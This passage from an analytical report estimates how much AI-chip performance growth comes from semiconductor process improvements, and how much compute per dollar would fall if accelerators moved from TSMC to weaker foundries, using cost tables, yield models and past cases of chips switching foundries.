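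But extra cores take up space on the chip, and smaller transistors make room for them. Epoch calls shrinking transistors arguably the dominant driver of GPU progress, and it predicted that progress would stop between 2027 and 2035 as the shrinking ended. It also warns against reading the coefficients as causal effects, because core counts and process size changed together.

In the same data, transistor counts doubled every 2.68 years, while average die area took a decade to double. Bigger dies therefore explain about a quarter of the growth in transistors, and greater density explains the other three quarters. If density also accounts for three quarters of the growth in cores, the process's share rises from 20% to almost 80%, though this correction is rough.

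Epoch measured 32-bit arithmetic and excluded Tensor Cores, so its study leaves out much of what made AI chips faster. Including those gains lowers the share that came from the manufacturing process. In natural logarithms, Epoch's GPUs improved by 0.29 a year, with the process contributing between 0.06 and 0.23. Del Sozzo and colleagues' FP16 trend of 62% a year is a logarithmic rate of 0.48. If the process contributed the same amount to both trends, it accounted for between 12% and 47% of FP16 growth. These figures are rough because the datasets cover different GPUs, but they reconcile the older studies with Dally's.

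### From Hopper to Blackwell on nearly the same process

Nvidia's Blackwell chips deliver more performance per dollar than its Hopper chips, though the manufacturing process changed little between the two generations. *Defying Moore* lists Hopper's H100 as a 5 nm chip, and Dally adds 4 nm to his list of processes when he extends it to Blackwell's B200. Both processes belong to TSMC's 5 nm family. Epoch's 2026 table puts the GB200, a Blackwell product, at 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar in the last quarter of 2025.

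The table below gives peak speeds without sparsity. The A100 figures come from slides hosted by the Association for Computing Machinery, the H100 figures from another of Dally's talks, and the figures for the B300, an updated Blackwell chip, from Del Sozzo and colleagues. Dally's published B200 speeds include sparsity, so the table shows half of each. Bit-operations are operations multiplied by the number of bits, using the number format that gives the highest total.

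| GPU | Process | 8-bit operations per second (10¹⁵) | Bit-operations per second (10¹⁵) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 0.62 | 5 | 400 W |
| H100 (2022) | 5 nm | 2 | 16 | 700 W |
| B200 (2024) | 4 nm | 5 | 40 | — |
| B300 (2025) | 4 nm | 4.5 | 56 | 1,100 W |

The B200 does 2.5 times as many bit-operations as the H100. Most of the gain comes from doubling the silicon, since the B200 has two dies, each as large as the printing equipment allows. Each die is also about 1.25 times as fast as an H100, which could reflect the improved process, a better design, higher power or all three. Dally raised the process factor from 2.5 to 3 between his two talks. This implies that the newer version of the process is 1.2 times as good, but his rounding makes that figure unreliable.

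Memory bandwidth kept pace with arithmetic throughput, rising from 3 to 8 terabytes per second, so the second die's arithmetic units would not sit idle for lack of data.

If a Blackwell chip has 2.5 times the performance of an H100 and 1.76 times the performance per dollar, its price must be about 1.4 times as high. Nvidia was in effect selling two dies for 1.4 times the price of one. The lower price per die accounts for more of the gain in performance per dollar than the extra speed of each die.

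In Epoch's table, the GB300, which uses the same generation of chip as the B300, is even higher, at 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar. The B300 has a higher bit-operation count than the B200 because its 4-bit arithmetic is much faster, although its 8-bit arithmetic is slightly slower. Del Sozzo and colleagues infer that Nvidia cut back the units for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations often need but AI doesn't, and reused their transistors. A designer could make the same choice on Samsung's or Intel's process, but customers who train in 8-bit formats would gain little from it.

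The comparison shows that accelerators can improve without a better process. It doesn't show how much performance Blackwell would lose on an older node, since Nvidia didn't build it on one. It also doesn't show how manufacturing costs changed, because Epoch uses sale prices, which include Nvidia's large profit margin. Nvidia might have accepted a smaller margin on each die, or cut the H100's price less than it could have. Such decisions affect the figures in the table. Measured against the H100's price in late 2024, the GB200's advantage was 1.9 times.

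It is also unclear how many times a designer could add silicon this way. Going from one large die to two doubles the silicon in each chip, and going from two to four would double it again. Without a more efficient process, power use would roughly double each time too.

### Do matrix units depend on the process too?

In Dally's breakdown, matrix units account for a factor of 12.5 and the process for a factor of 3, as if the two were independent. But matrix units take up space and draw power. A designer could have built Tensor Cores in the K20X's 28 nm process, but far fewer would have fit on a die. Some of the factor of 12.5 is therefore due to the process.

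Scaling estimates in *Defying Moore* support this objection. Between 16 nm and 5 nm, transistors became about 5.3 times denser, and the power needed for the same circuit fell by a factor of three. Dally attributes only a 2.5-fold gain to process improvements up to the H100, although he starts from the older 28 nm process. His figure looks more like a saving in energy than a gain in density. The extra transistors that greater density allowed probably appear elsewhere in his table, under matrix units.

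Still, much of the benefit of a matrix unit doesn't depend on dense transistors. Dally estimates that on a 45 nm process, which was already old when Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores, fetching and decoding an instruction and its data takes about 30 picojoules, while a single 16-bit multiply-and-add takes 1.5. A matrix instruction does 110 picojoules' worth of arithmetic for the same overhead, which reduces the overhead from about 95% of the energy to about 21%. Fuchs and Wentzlaff give the example of Google's first TPU, which was built on a 28 nm process. Google's engineers reported that TPUs improved the energy efficiency of neural networks by 80 times compared with CPUs.

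Narrower formats need the process even less. Arithmetic units for narrow numbers are smaller, so they free up space on the die.

The manufacturing process affects large chips mainly through power use. Fuchs and Wentzlaff estimate that an 800 mm² chip at 5 nm would lose about 70% of its potential throughput if it had to stay within 800 watts. Power limits keep designers from using all the transistors they can fit, so higher density improves performance less than the transistor count suggests.

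Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200 allow a rough test. The A100 uses a 7 nm process, while the H100 and B200 both use processes in the 5 nm family. *Defying Moore*'s estimates for the step from 7 nm to 5 nm are 1.8 times the density, 1.4 times less power and 1.45 times the speed. The table below shows how much of the logarithmic growth in bit-operations came from the process, depending on which of these advantages the chips could use.

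| What the newer process supplied | Factor | Share, A100 to H100 (3.2×) | Share, A100 to B200 (8×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower power only | 1.4 | 30% | 17% |
| Greater density only | 1.8 | 51% | 29% |
| Greater density and higher speed | 2.6 | 83% | 47% |

The top row fits a designer with a fixed power budget, but the H100 draws 1.75 times as much power as the A100, which let Nvidia use more of the extra density. The bottom row overstates the contribution of the manufacturing process. Using all the extra density and speed would have taken about 1.9 times the A100's power, slightly more than the H100 draws, and would leave very little of the gain attributable to the improved design.

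The right-hand column is a better guide to long-run growth because it covers one product generation with a full node change and one without. Its figures include no gain from the small move from 5 nm to 4 nm. Including Dally's factor of 1.2 for that move would raise them to 26%, 38% and 55%.

So the objection is partly right. Dally's 25% on the bit-operation measure is towards the low end of the range, and the process could plausibly account for somewhat more, especially if buyers keep accepting higher power. For the share to reach 80%, as in the older studies of graphics chips, most of the improvement in Tensor Cores and die size would have to depend on the process.

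### Peak speed and useful work

All these shares refer to peak speed, and a better process adds less to the speed of actual work. *Defying Moore* divides a neural network's running time into parts limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by delays. A newer process greatly speeds up the arithmetic, does nothing for memory bandwidth and helps a little with delays:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{r_{\text{memory}}}{1} + \dfrac{r_{\text{arithmetic}}}{14.5} + \dfrac{r_{\text{delay}}}{2.6}}$$

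Each r is a share of the original running time, and the number below it is the gain from moving from 12 nm to 3 nm. The 14.5 is the gain in peak arithmetic speed, which combines greater density with faster switching. For large language models, *Defying Moore* uses shares of 26% for memory, 64% for arithmetic and 10% for delay, which give an overall speed-up of only 2.9 times. The step from 5 nm to 3 nm alone gives a speed-up of only about 1.1 times.

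The model predicted a gain of 2.3 times for BERT, an early language model, from Nvidia's V100 to the A100, but the measured gain was 2.1 times. It also somewhat overestimated the gain for most of the other networks. But the model holds memory bandwidth fixed, while Nvidia has usually increased bandwidth and arithmetic together. With faster memory, arithmetic limits the chip more of the time, so the manufacturing process matters more. A factor of 1.1 therefore probably understates the performance lost by going back from 3 nm to 5 nm, though it does show why a density figure shouldn't be treated as a performance figure.

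*Defying Moore* goes further, arguing that a well-specialised 12 nm chip could outperform both the A100 and the H100. It bases this on Galileo, a chip design that is not on sale. Even if the claim is correct, losing newer processes would still be a setback, because a designer could make the same chip faster by building it at 3 nm. Better design could bring performance back to its earlier level, but it would still be below that of the chips TSMC would otherwise have made.

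### A range for the process's share

The manufacturing process plausibly accounts for 15% to 50% of growth in peak performance, measured in bit-operations, with 30% as a central estimate. The low end applies if chips have a tight power budget and designers keep finding better ways to use their transistors. The high end treats much of the room and power that matrix units need as a contribution of the process. The central estimate is a judgement, but it is close to both Dally's adjusted figure of 25% and the 29% that density alone would explain between the A100 and B200.

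For recent processes, the share may be in the lower half of the range. *Defying Moore* estimates that the step from 12 nm to 7 nm made transistors 2.5 times denser and cut power by about 40%, while the step from 5 nm to 3 nm made them 1.6 times denser and saved no power. But design gains could shrink too. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that past growth rates will continue, because narrower formats and additional dies may soon bring diminishing returns. If design gains slow faster than process gains, the process's share will rise.

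The node share f is a fraction of the growth in FLOP per dollar, so the 15% to 50% range is not a direct estimate of it. An estimate of f has to include the higher price of each wafer, which cancels part of a newer process's advantage, and the electricity that the process can save over the years a chip is in use.

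## What an older process adds to the price of a chip and its electricity

A second way to estimate the level drop k is to break down what a buyer pays for an accelerator and the electricity to run it, then identify which of those costs would rise on an older process. The processor itself is a small part of the total.

### The cost of a working die

A die that works costs the price of the wafer divided by the number of working dies on it:

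$$C = \frac{W}{N \times Y}$$

W is the wafer price, N the number of dies that fit on the wafer, and Y the yield. Yield depends on the area of the die, A, and the number of defects per unit of area, D. *Floorplet* (2023), which deals with chips assembled from several dies, uses a standard formula called the negative binomial model:

$$Y = \left(1 + \frac{A D}{\alpha}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

The parameter α is lower when defects cluster, and clustering raises the yield of large dies. The examples below use α = 3, a typical value.

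To estimate the cost of Nvidia's B200, Epoch AI assumes a wafer price of $17,000 on TSMC's 4NP process, two dies of about 800 mm² each, and a most likely yield of 60%. About 64 such dies fit on a wafer and about 38 of them work, so each working die costs around $440. In the formula, a 60% yield corresponds to 0.07 defects per square centimetre. *DCRA* (2023) uses the same number for a 7 nm process. It gives the unit as square millimetres, which must be a slip, because an 800 mm² die would then have 56 defects on average.

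Wafer prices for Samsung and Intel are harder to estimate. Foundries don't publish them, and outside estimates differ even for TSMC: *DCRA* assumes $6,047 for a 7 nm wafer, while a 2020 estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is $9,346. Intel's accounts give a rough idea of the price it would need. 권 reports that Intel's foundry business lost $2.09 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $5.77 billion. To break even on the same output, it would have had to charge 36% more. Adding 36% to the $17,000 wafer gives about $23,000. This estimate is crude, because Intel's costs include developing future processes and most of its foundry revenue comes from Intel itself. But the price should cover Intel's losses, because k compares prices that chipmakers could sustain.

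*Chiplet Actuary* (2022) uses 0.13 defects per square centimetre for a 7 nm process early in its life, and *CATCH* (2025), another cost model, uses 0.5 for 3 nm. For a phone chip of one square centimetre, the formula gives a yield of 88% at the lower figure and 63% at the higher one. The 63% is a little better than the latest reported yields for Samsung's 2 nm process.

| Case | Wafer price | Defects per cm² | Yield at 800 mm² | Cost per die | Cost of two dies |
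|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 4NP | $17,000 | 0.07 | 60% | $440 | $890 |
| Samsung or Intel, early-life defects | $17,000 | 0.13 | 41% | $650 | $1,300 |
| The same, at Intel's break-even price | $23,000 | 0.13 | 41% | $880 | $1,760 |
| Samsung or Intel, *CATCH*'s 3 nm defects | $17,000 | 0.5 | 8% | $3,370 | $6,750 |

A designer facing the defect rate in the last row would use dies smaller than 800 mm². At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a 200 mm² die has a yield of 42%, and about 306 fit on a wafer. Eight working dies, which match the total area of the B200's two, would cost about $1,050. Splitting the processor also adds overhead, because the dies need more complicated packaging and connecting circuits that take up area. *Chiplet Actuary* puts this overhead at more than 50% for designs that connect dies through a layer of silicon, at least on a mature 14 nm process. But it also finds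 that defects account for over half the manufacturing cost of a single 800 mm² chip at 5 nm, so smaller dies could still save a lot.

For a weaker foundry, it is reasonable to plan for the logic cost to double, to roughly $1,800 per accelerator. That figure covers the defects expected on large dies early in a process's life, at a price that would keep Intel solvent. It also covers a much worse defect rate if the designer uses small dies.

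### Do newer nodes still make transistors cheaper?

These examples compare foundries, but an older node also fits fewer transistors on each wafer. If newer nodes still made each transistor much cheaper, going back one node would raise the cost of logic further.

TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* estimates that cost per transistor fell 20% to 30% a year in the industry's first era, when each new node doubled density. Wafers later became more expensive. *Exploiting Challenges of Sub-20 nm CMOS for Affordable Technology Scaling* (2015) reproduces an Nvidia chart that projected a dramatic rise in wafer prices below 20 nm.

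Zvi Or-Bach argued in 2014 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at 28 nm. At a major chip conference in 2023, Google's Milind Shah agreed, saying it had stayed flat from one generation to the next. Or-Bach runs a company that develops 3D-stacked circuits, so he stands to benefit if ordinary shrinking ends, while Google's interest is that of a large buyer of transistors. According to PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago*, Shah's chart of the cost of 100 million logic gates shows 5 nm and 3 nm as slightly more expensive than 28 nm, though the magazine questions whether that can be right.

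By contrast, *ChipletPart* (2025) cites estimates that logic circuits shrank about tenfold between 45 nm and 10 nm while the cost of a wafer rose about 2.6 times. The same circuit would cost about a quarter as much. But some of that fall happened before 28 nm, where the trend supposedly ended. The estimate also covers only logic. *ChipletPart* notes that the memory circuits on a processor shrink much less, so the cost of a whole chip falls less than the cost of its logic.

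In a 2020 CSET report, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann estimated the price of an imaginary GPU on different processes, keeping the number of transistors the same. Their estimates cover four nodes after 28 nm.

| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass production began | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |

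According to Leiphone's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan* (2020), the chip has 90.7 billion transistors and covers 610 mm² at 5 nm. At the density the model uses for 16 nm, it would cover about 3,600 mm², far more than a single die can. The price per chip fell by 30% between 16 nm and 7 nm, then rose by 2% at 5 nm. The fall between 16 nm and 7 nm contradicts the strict version of Or-Bach's claim.

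In Khan and Mann's table, a chip costs about the same at 7 nm as at 5 nm partly because the 7 nm equipment was older. They charged each wafer for the value its equipment lost in 2020, and the other costs and profit are always about three times that charge. The 7 nm lines had less value left to lose, but when new they cost 85% as much per wafer of capacity as the 5 nm lines. If both were equally new, the same ratios would put a 7 nm wafer at about $14,500 and the chip at about $360, about 50% more than at 5 nm.

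An older process is cheap mainly when its factory is already paid for, and after a loss of Taiwan, Samsung and Intel would have to build many new production lines. The most likely substitutes, Samsung's SF2 and Intel's 18A, use the same new gate-all-around transistors as TSMC's N2, though their results are closer to N3's. Switching to these processes is expensive because much of the existing equipment can't be reused. According to Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, chipmakers could reuse 60% to 70% of their equipment at the last major transition, but gate-all-around transistors and power wires on the back of the chip make much of it obsolete. Buyers could therefore pay 2 nm wafer prices for 3 nm performance.

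The two sides disagree less about the newest nodes than about the past decade. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, says improvements in density, power and chip cost have slowed to a crawl. Logic made one generation back probably costs between the same and 50% more per transistor, which is within the doubling above. A designer could then keep the same number of transistors without paying much more, but the chip would be larger and draw more power.

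### Logic is a small part of an accelerator's cost

Even doubling the cost of logic adds only moderately to the cost of an accelerator. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost as follows, with "other" as the remainder.

| Component of a B200 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% |
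| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Other | $500 | 8% |
| Total | $6,400 | 100% |

The estimate of packaging losses is very uncertain, ranging from $420 to $1,700. The total is in line with an earlier estimate of about $6,000 from the investment bank Raymond James, reported by Tom's Hardware. The B200 isn't unusual. Epoch AI estimates that logic made up 13% of component spending across Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips in the last quarter of 2025, with a range of 10% to 16%. Memory's share had risen from 52% to 63% in under two years.

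Nvidia reportedly sells a B200 for $30,000 to $40,000, so the logic dies account for less than 3% of the price. Epoch puts Nvidia's gross margin on the chip at around 80%. The company's overall margin is about 73%, since it sells most of its Blackwell chips inside servers and racks that probably have lower margins.

Suppose the cost of logic doubles. The dies themselves cost $900 more, and failed packages waste about $200 more of them, so the accelerator costs about $7,500 to make instead of $6,400. What the buyer pays depends on Nvidia's pricing:

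| | Production cost | Price | Price increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $6,400 | $35,000 | — |
| After, same margin in dollars | $7,500 | $36,100 | 3% |
| After, same margin in percent | $7,500 | $41,000 | 17% |

The first rule is more plausible if the price depends mainly on what a chip is worth to customers rather than on production cost. Nvidia could then even absorb the whole cost increase and still make over $27,000 on each chip. The second rule fits a company whose investors watch its percentage margin and whose competitors face the same higher costs. Nvidia would probably set a price between those the two rules give, but the choice of rule changes the answer more than any of the disputes about wafer prices do.

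### The price basis can hide the process

Profit margins can greatly affect measured performance per dollar. In Epoch's table, Google's TPU v6e scored 5.88 in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 1 for an H100. Part of that gap arises because Epoch prices the two chips differently. For the H100 it uses the price Nvidia charges customers, which includes Nvidia's margin. For the TPU it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, because Google made these chips mostly for its own data centres.

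Raymond James estimated that an H100 costs about $3,100 to make, while Epoch's 2025 price is $26,000. Priced at $3,100, the H100 would have a performance per dollar of 8.4 on the same scale, higher than the TPU's. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Google, whose costs include its partners' profit, but Nvidia's margin quite possibly explains the TPU's entire lead.

An estimate of k therefore has to use one price basis throughout. If Google built more of its own chips after losing access to TSMC, the average buyer's computing power per dollar might rise even as the processors got worse. The 17% increase is the better guide for a chip priced at procurement cost, because that price includes no large Nvidia margin to dilute the extra logic cost. This assumes that the chip's cost breakdown resembles the B200's and that its manufacturing partners keep their percentage margins.

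### Electricity and the building around the chip

An older process also uses more power for each operation. TechInsights' *It's Getting Hot In Here* reports that foundries typically claim a 20% to 30% reduction in power per transistor at each new node, but that rising resistance in the chip's wires offsets some of this. At the claimed rates, going back one node would increase power for the same work by 25% to 43%.

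The size of the penalty depends on electricity's share of the total cost. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that xAI's Colossus supercomputer had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed about 300 megawatts. That is $35,000 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of servers, networking and cooling. Over four years at full load, each chip would use about 52,600 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $4,200, or 12% of the hardware cost.

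The cost of the building and its power supply also rises with the number of watts. *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America* puts construction of Chinese data centres at $5.5 million to $6.5 million per megawatt. At $6 million, a chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts requires $9,000 of construction. If the building lasts through three sets of chips, a third of that, or $3,000, counts towards the cost of each chip. The total cost over the chip's life is then about $42,200, of which $7,200, or 17%, is for power and the facilities to deliver it.

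American data centres probably cost more to build. *From Electrons to Tokens*, by Fighter's World, summarises a Stanford lecture in which Chase Lochmiller, who runs the data-centre company Crusoe, put GPUs at only half of the full cost. At that ratio, Colossus would need another $35,000 per chip for power equipment, buildings and labour. With the same division by three, power and facilities would make up 31% of the total.

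An owner with electricity to spare could accept the higher power draw. Each chip would work as fast as before, and only the power-related 17% of the bill would grow. Total cost would increase by 4% to 7%, or by 8% to 13% using Lochmiller's figures.

If power is the limit, the penalty is larger, because the owner can't make up the difference with a bigger electricity bill and gets fewer operations from the same spending on chips, servers and buildings. The size of the loss depends on the design. According to the figures that accompany CSET's table, a 5 nm chip uses 30% less power than a 7 nm chip at the same performance, but runs only 15% faster at the same power. Chips become more efficient when they run slower, so a designer who can afford the silicon could keep all the arithmetic units and lower the clock speed, and the cost per operation would rise by about 15%. If the designer had to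 remove or switch off units to stay within the power limit, the cost could rise by as much as 43%.

Opinions differ on whether wafer supply or power is the tighter limit on computing today. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying the bottleneck is his company's wafer supply, "not the power consumption." CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* argues that power could limit American computing. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the power needs of the leading systems have doubled every year, while their performance per watt has improved by about 34% a year.

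While chips were scarce after the loss of Taiwan, many data centres would have spare power. Once chip supply had caught up (the case k describes), power could well limit computing more than chip supply did, and the loss of process efficiency would then affect data-centre owners more than during the shortage.

### Where the tenfold estimates come from

This report's estimate of the extra electricity cost is far smaller than the best-known one. CSET's *AI Chips* (Khan and Mann, 2020) concludes that older AI chips cost at least ten times as much to use as state-of-the-art ones, mainly because of the electricity they use. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) makes the same comparison over a chip's three-year life.

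That claim covers a much bigger step in technology. Khan counts everything at 16 nm or below as state of the art, a group that spanned four generations at the time. Samsung and Intel would both fall well within it. His "old technology" chips are older than 16 nm, and the model in the full report goes back to 90 nm. Buteau, summarising a 2026 paper by Wenqiang Lu, repeats an even larger figure from this kind of model, a 33-fold advantage for leading nodes over trailing ones. Buteau warns that the figure depends on the chip's design, how heavily owners use the chip, and the price of electricity.

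Electricity's share of the total also depends on the price of the chip. eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs* gives the full cost of CSET's hypothetical 5 nm chip as $426, with $238 for manufacturing, $108 for design and $80 for packaging and testing. That figure excludes high-bandwidth memory and Nvidia's margin. If such a chip drew 300 watts, it would use about $630 of electricity in three years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than the cost of the chip. For Colossus, the hardware costs about eight times as much as four years of electricity. Khan and Mann compared production costs, which was reasonable for their purpose, but electricity is a much smaller part of what buyers pay today.

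Yadav and Reason estimate that older nodes such as SMIC's might multiply the cost of training by up to 10 to 20. This estimate may have similar origins, since they cite Khan and Mann elsewhere in their report, though not for this figure. The estimate is hard to reproduce for SMIC's 7 nm process, which is two generations behind 3 nm. Two generations at the worst power penalty multiply costs by 2.0. An 8% yield on large dies, with Nvidia's percentage margin on top, roughly doubles the lifetime cost of each chip. Together they make computing about four times as expensive as at 3 nm, or under six times as expensive as at 2 nm. SMIC's wafers may also cost considerably more than TSMC's, so ten times isn't impossible. For Samsung or Intel, even the lower end of the range is far too high, because power alone would produce a tenfold penalty only if they were more than six generations behind.

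### A cost-based range for k

The table below combines these costs for a substitute one generation behind. It assumes that the cost of logic doubles. It also uses the $42,200 lifetime cost of a Colossus chip, with the B200's production costs in place of that chip's own. Each entry is the factor by which the cost of an operation rises.

| | Same margin in dollars | Same margin in percent |
|---|---|---|
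| Chip keeps its speed and draws more power | 1.07–1.10 | 1.19–1.22 |
| Chip keeps its power and runs slower | 1.18–1.47 | 1.31–1.63 |

The factors in the top row are a little too low. A chip needs all its transistors to keep its speed, and they take up more area and need more packaging on a less dense process. If the area grew by 60%, and packaging costs and losses grew with it, these factors would rise to about 1.1 and 1.4. The bottom right entry is probably too high, because a slower chip needs less memory to keep it supplied with data and customers would resist paying more for it.

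For a lag of one generation, k is therefore about 1.1 to 1.6, with a central estimate of 1.3. For two generations, the same assumptions give 1.1 to 2.3. The range is wide mainly because of Nvidia's pricing and the power limit. Uncertainty about wafer prices matters much less because logic is such a small part of the total.

This range also allows a correction to the node share f, the fraction of growth in FLOP per dollar that comes from better processes. If losing L years of process improvement lowers FLOP per dollar by a factor k, then

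$$f = \frac{\ln k}{g L}$$

Epoch finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, so g is 0.40. With a lag of 2.5 years, gL is almost exactly 1, so f is the natural logarithm of k. Here k has to exclude the poorer yields and higher wafer prices of a weaker foundry, because they aren't part of the gain from one node to the next. That leaves the power penalty, which raises costs by 4% to 43%, so f is between 4% and 36%.

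The process's share of growth in peak performance was higher, at 15% to 50%, partly because peak performance doesn't include the price of the wafer. But the cost figures may be too low, since the 4% case assumes a designer can always add silicon to make up for lower density. The cost and performance ranges overlap from 15% to 36%, which supports a central estimate for f of about 25%, down from 30% for performance alone.

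## What happened when chips moved to a weaker foundry

Chip designers have changed foundries before, and their experience offers a check on the cost-based estimate that k is between 1.1 and 1.6. Apple and Qualcomm each ordered nearly the same chip from both Samsung and TSMC. Nvidia put a generation of graphics cards on an older Samsung process. Huawei is the closest precedent because it lost all access to TSMC in 2020, but trade bans complicate almost every number in its case.

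### Moving a design

When a chip moves to another foundry, engineers can keep its logical description, meaning what each block computes and how the blocks connect, but they have to redo most of the physical design. Each foundry has its own design rules, such as how close together two wires may run, and its own library of cells, the small ready-made circuits that make up most of a chip. Engineers have to rebuild the layout from the new library and check that signals still arrive on time. They also have to replace the circuits that connect the chip to its memory and to other chips, because specialists tune those for one process.

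The designer then sends the finished layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out, and the foundry makes a set of masks, the stencils that carry the circuit patterns. The first wafers typically take three or four months. Engineers test the chips, correct any faults with new masks and often run more wafers. The chip also has to pass reliability tests before customers will accept it. One of these typically runs samples hot for 1,000 hours, or six weeks. The foundry raises production only after the chip passes, usually while still improving the yield. Even if nothing goes badly wrong, two passes through the fab plus testing can take most of a year after the layout is finished.

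AnandTech's *Apple's A9 SoC Is Dual Sourced From Samsung & TSMC* says that using two foundries essentially means taping out the same chip twice, an expense few companies besides Apple can take on without significant risk. The exception is when the two fabs have nearly identical processes, which is why TSMC's Arizona plants would be convenient substitutes.

The cost of moving a design to another foundry would hardly matter to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects the company to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. If the move cost $1 billion, a deliberately high figure, spreading it over that year's output would add $170 to the cost of a chip that sells for about $40,000. For a start-up that sells 50,000 chips, the same move would add $20,000 per chip.

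The delay from changing foundries is harder to overcome with money. CSET found that Huawei needed at least two years to redesign its AI chip and have it manufactured in China. More recently, Tesla signed a contract with Samsung for its AI6 chip in July 2025, and volume production now looks likely in late 2027, according to The Korea Herald. That is about two and a half years, but AI6 is a new design and Samsung also had to finish the factory.

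### Apple's A9 and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8

In 2015 Apple sold the iPhone 6s with either of two versions of its A9 processor, one made on Samsung's 14 nm process and the other on TSMC's 16 nm process. The chips had the same design and went into the same phone at the same time, so this is about as clean a comparison of foundries as the public is likely to get. Samsung's version covered 96 mm² and TSMC's 104.5 mm², so Samsung's was slightly denser.

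Early reports suggested that Samsung's version of the chip was much less efficient. Ubergizmo (2015) described a user whose iPhone with a TSMC chip lasted 7 hours 50 minutes in a benchmark, while his iPhone with a Samsung chip lasted 6 hours 5 minutes. The difference mostly disappeared in more careful tests. Apple put it at 2% to 3% of battery life, and Consumer Reports measured 1% to 2%, according to Ars Technica's *Consumer Reports* (2015). Ars Technica's own tests favoured TSMC in most categories, according to 9to5Mac's *New data shows TSMC A9 chip slightly outpaces Samsung version* (2015). Tom's Hardware's *iPhone 6s* found that the phone with the Samsung chip lasted 3% longer in one test and 11% longer in another, at practically the same speed.

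Heavy benchmarks and small samples could have inflated the early gap. AnandTech's *Analyzing Apple's Statement on TSMC and Samsung A9 SoCs* argues that a heavy benchmark such as Geekbench exaggerates differences compared with ordinary mixed use, perhaps because the smaller Samsung chip ran hotter. Chips from the same foundry also vary, so comparing one phone from each is weak evidence of a difference between the foundries.

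Battery life, by contrast, understates the difference between processors, because the screen and radio also use power. If the processor accounts for a third of a phone's consumption, a 3% difference in battery life could mean a 9% difference in the processor's power use. An accelerator under full load would show all of that difference. Even so, the A9 implies a k of only about 1.0 to 1.1. Samsung was roughly level with TSMC in 2015, so this result reflects the effect of switching foundries more than the effect of a weaker process.

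Samsung did worse in Qualcomm's case. The Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, launched at the end of 2021, used Samsung's 4 nm process. Six months later Qualcomm launched the 8+ Gen 1, essentially the same design on TSMC's 4 nm process. Qualcomm advertised 10% more speed, and up to 30% less power for the main processor cores and the graphics unit. It claimed about 15% less power for the whole chip.

By those figures, Samsung's version used up to 43% more power in the processor cores than TSMC's, and about 18% more overall. The 43% equals the high estimate for going back a full process generation, though both foundries called their process 4 nm. But the figures are Qualcomm's own claims for an upgraded product, which it had extra months to tune. Qualcomm doesn't publish what it pays for wafers, so this case provides no cost figure. The six months between launches isn't the transfer time, because work on the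 TSMC version must have begun well before the Samsung version went on sale.

Samsung and TSMC share production of Tesla's AI5 self-driving chip, which will eventually allow a comparison of the two foundries on an AI chip. Samsung's production should increase only from 2027, so nobody outside the companies can compare finished products yet.

### Nvidia's cheaper process for graphics cards

In 2020 Nvidia released its A100 data-centre GPU, made on TSMC's 7 nm process, and its GeForce 30 graphics cards, whose chips were made on Samsung's 8 nm process, a refinement of Samsung's 10 nm generation. Nvidia's published transistor counts and die sizes imply about 66 million transistors per square millimetre for the A100 and about 45 million for the largest GeForce chip. Some of that gap comes from the designs, because the A100 has much more on-chip memory, which packs transistors densely.

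The industry widely believed that Samsung's wafers were cheaper. Nvidia never sold the same card on both processes, so the closest comparison is between cards from before and after the move. The table uses Nvidia's launch prices and its specifications for 32-bit arithmetic.

| Card | Process | Price | Trillion operations per second | Power | Billion operations per second per dollar | Billion operations per second per watt |
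|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 (2018) | TSMC 12 nm | $699 | 10.1 | 215 W | 14 | 47 |
| RTX 3080 (2020) | Samsung 8 nm | $699 | 29.8 | 320 W | 43 | 93 |
| RTX 4080 (2022) | TSMC 5 nm family | $1,199 | 48.7 | 320 W | 41 | 152 |

Performance per dollar tripled when Nvidia moved to Samsung, then fell slightly when it returned to TSMC on a process nearly two generations better. Performance per watt rose by 63% with the return to TSMC. The older process seems to have cost buyers of the Samsung cards mainly through their electricity bills.

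The tripling overstates the gain for gamers, because Nvidia had doubled the number of 32-bit units that could work at once without doubling everything around them. Games ran perhaps 60% to 70% faster. Power use rose by about half, so the gain in efficiency was small for a new generation.

The RTX 4080's price also reflected more than its cost. Nvidia set it after a boom in graphics-card prices, and in January 2024 replaced the card with a slightly faster one at $999. The new card's performance per dollar was about 23% higher than the RTX 3080's, whereas the original 4080's had been slightly lower. Nvidia's pricing accounted for most of that difference, since the chip barely changed. A cheap older process can hold FLOP per dollar roughly steady, at least for a buyer who doesn't mind the heat. Heat matters more to data-centre owners, and Nvidia kept its data-centre flagship at TSMC.

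### Huawei's first chips from SMIC

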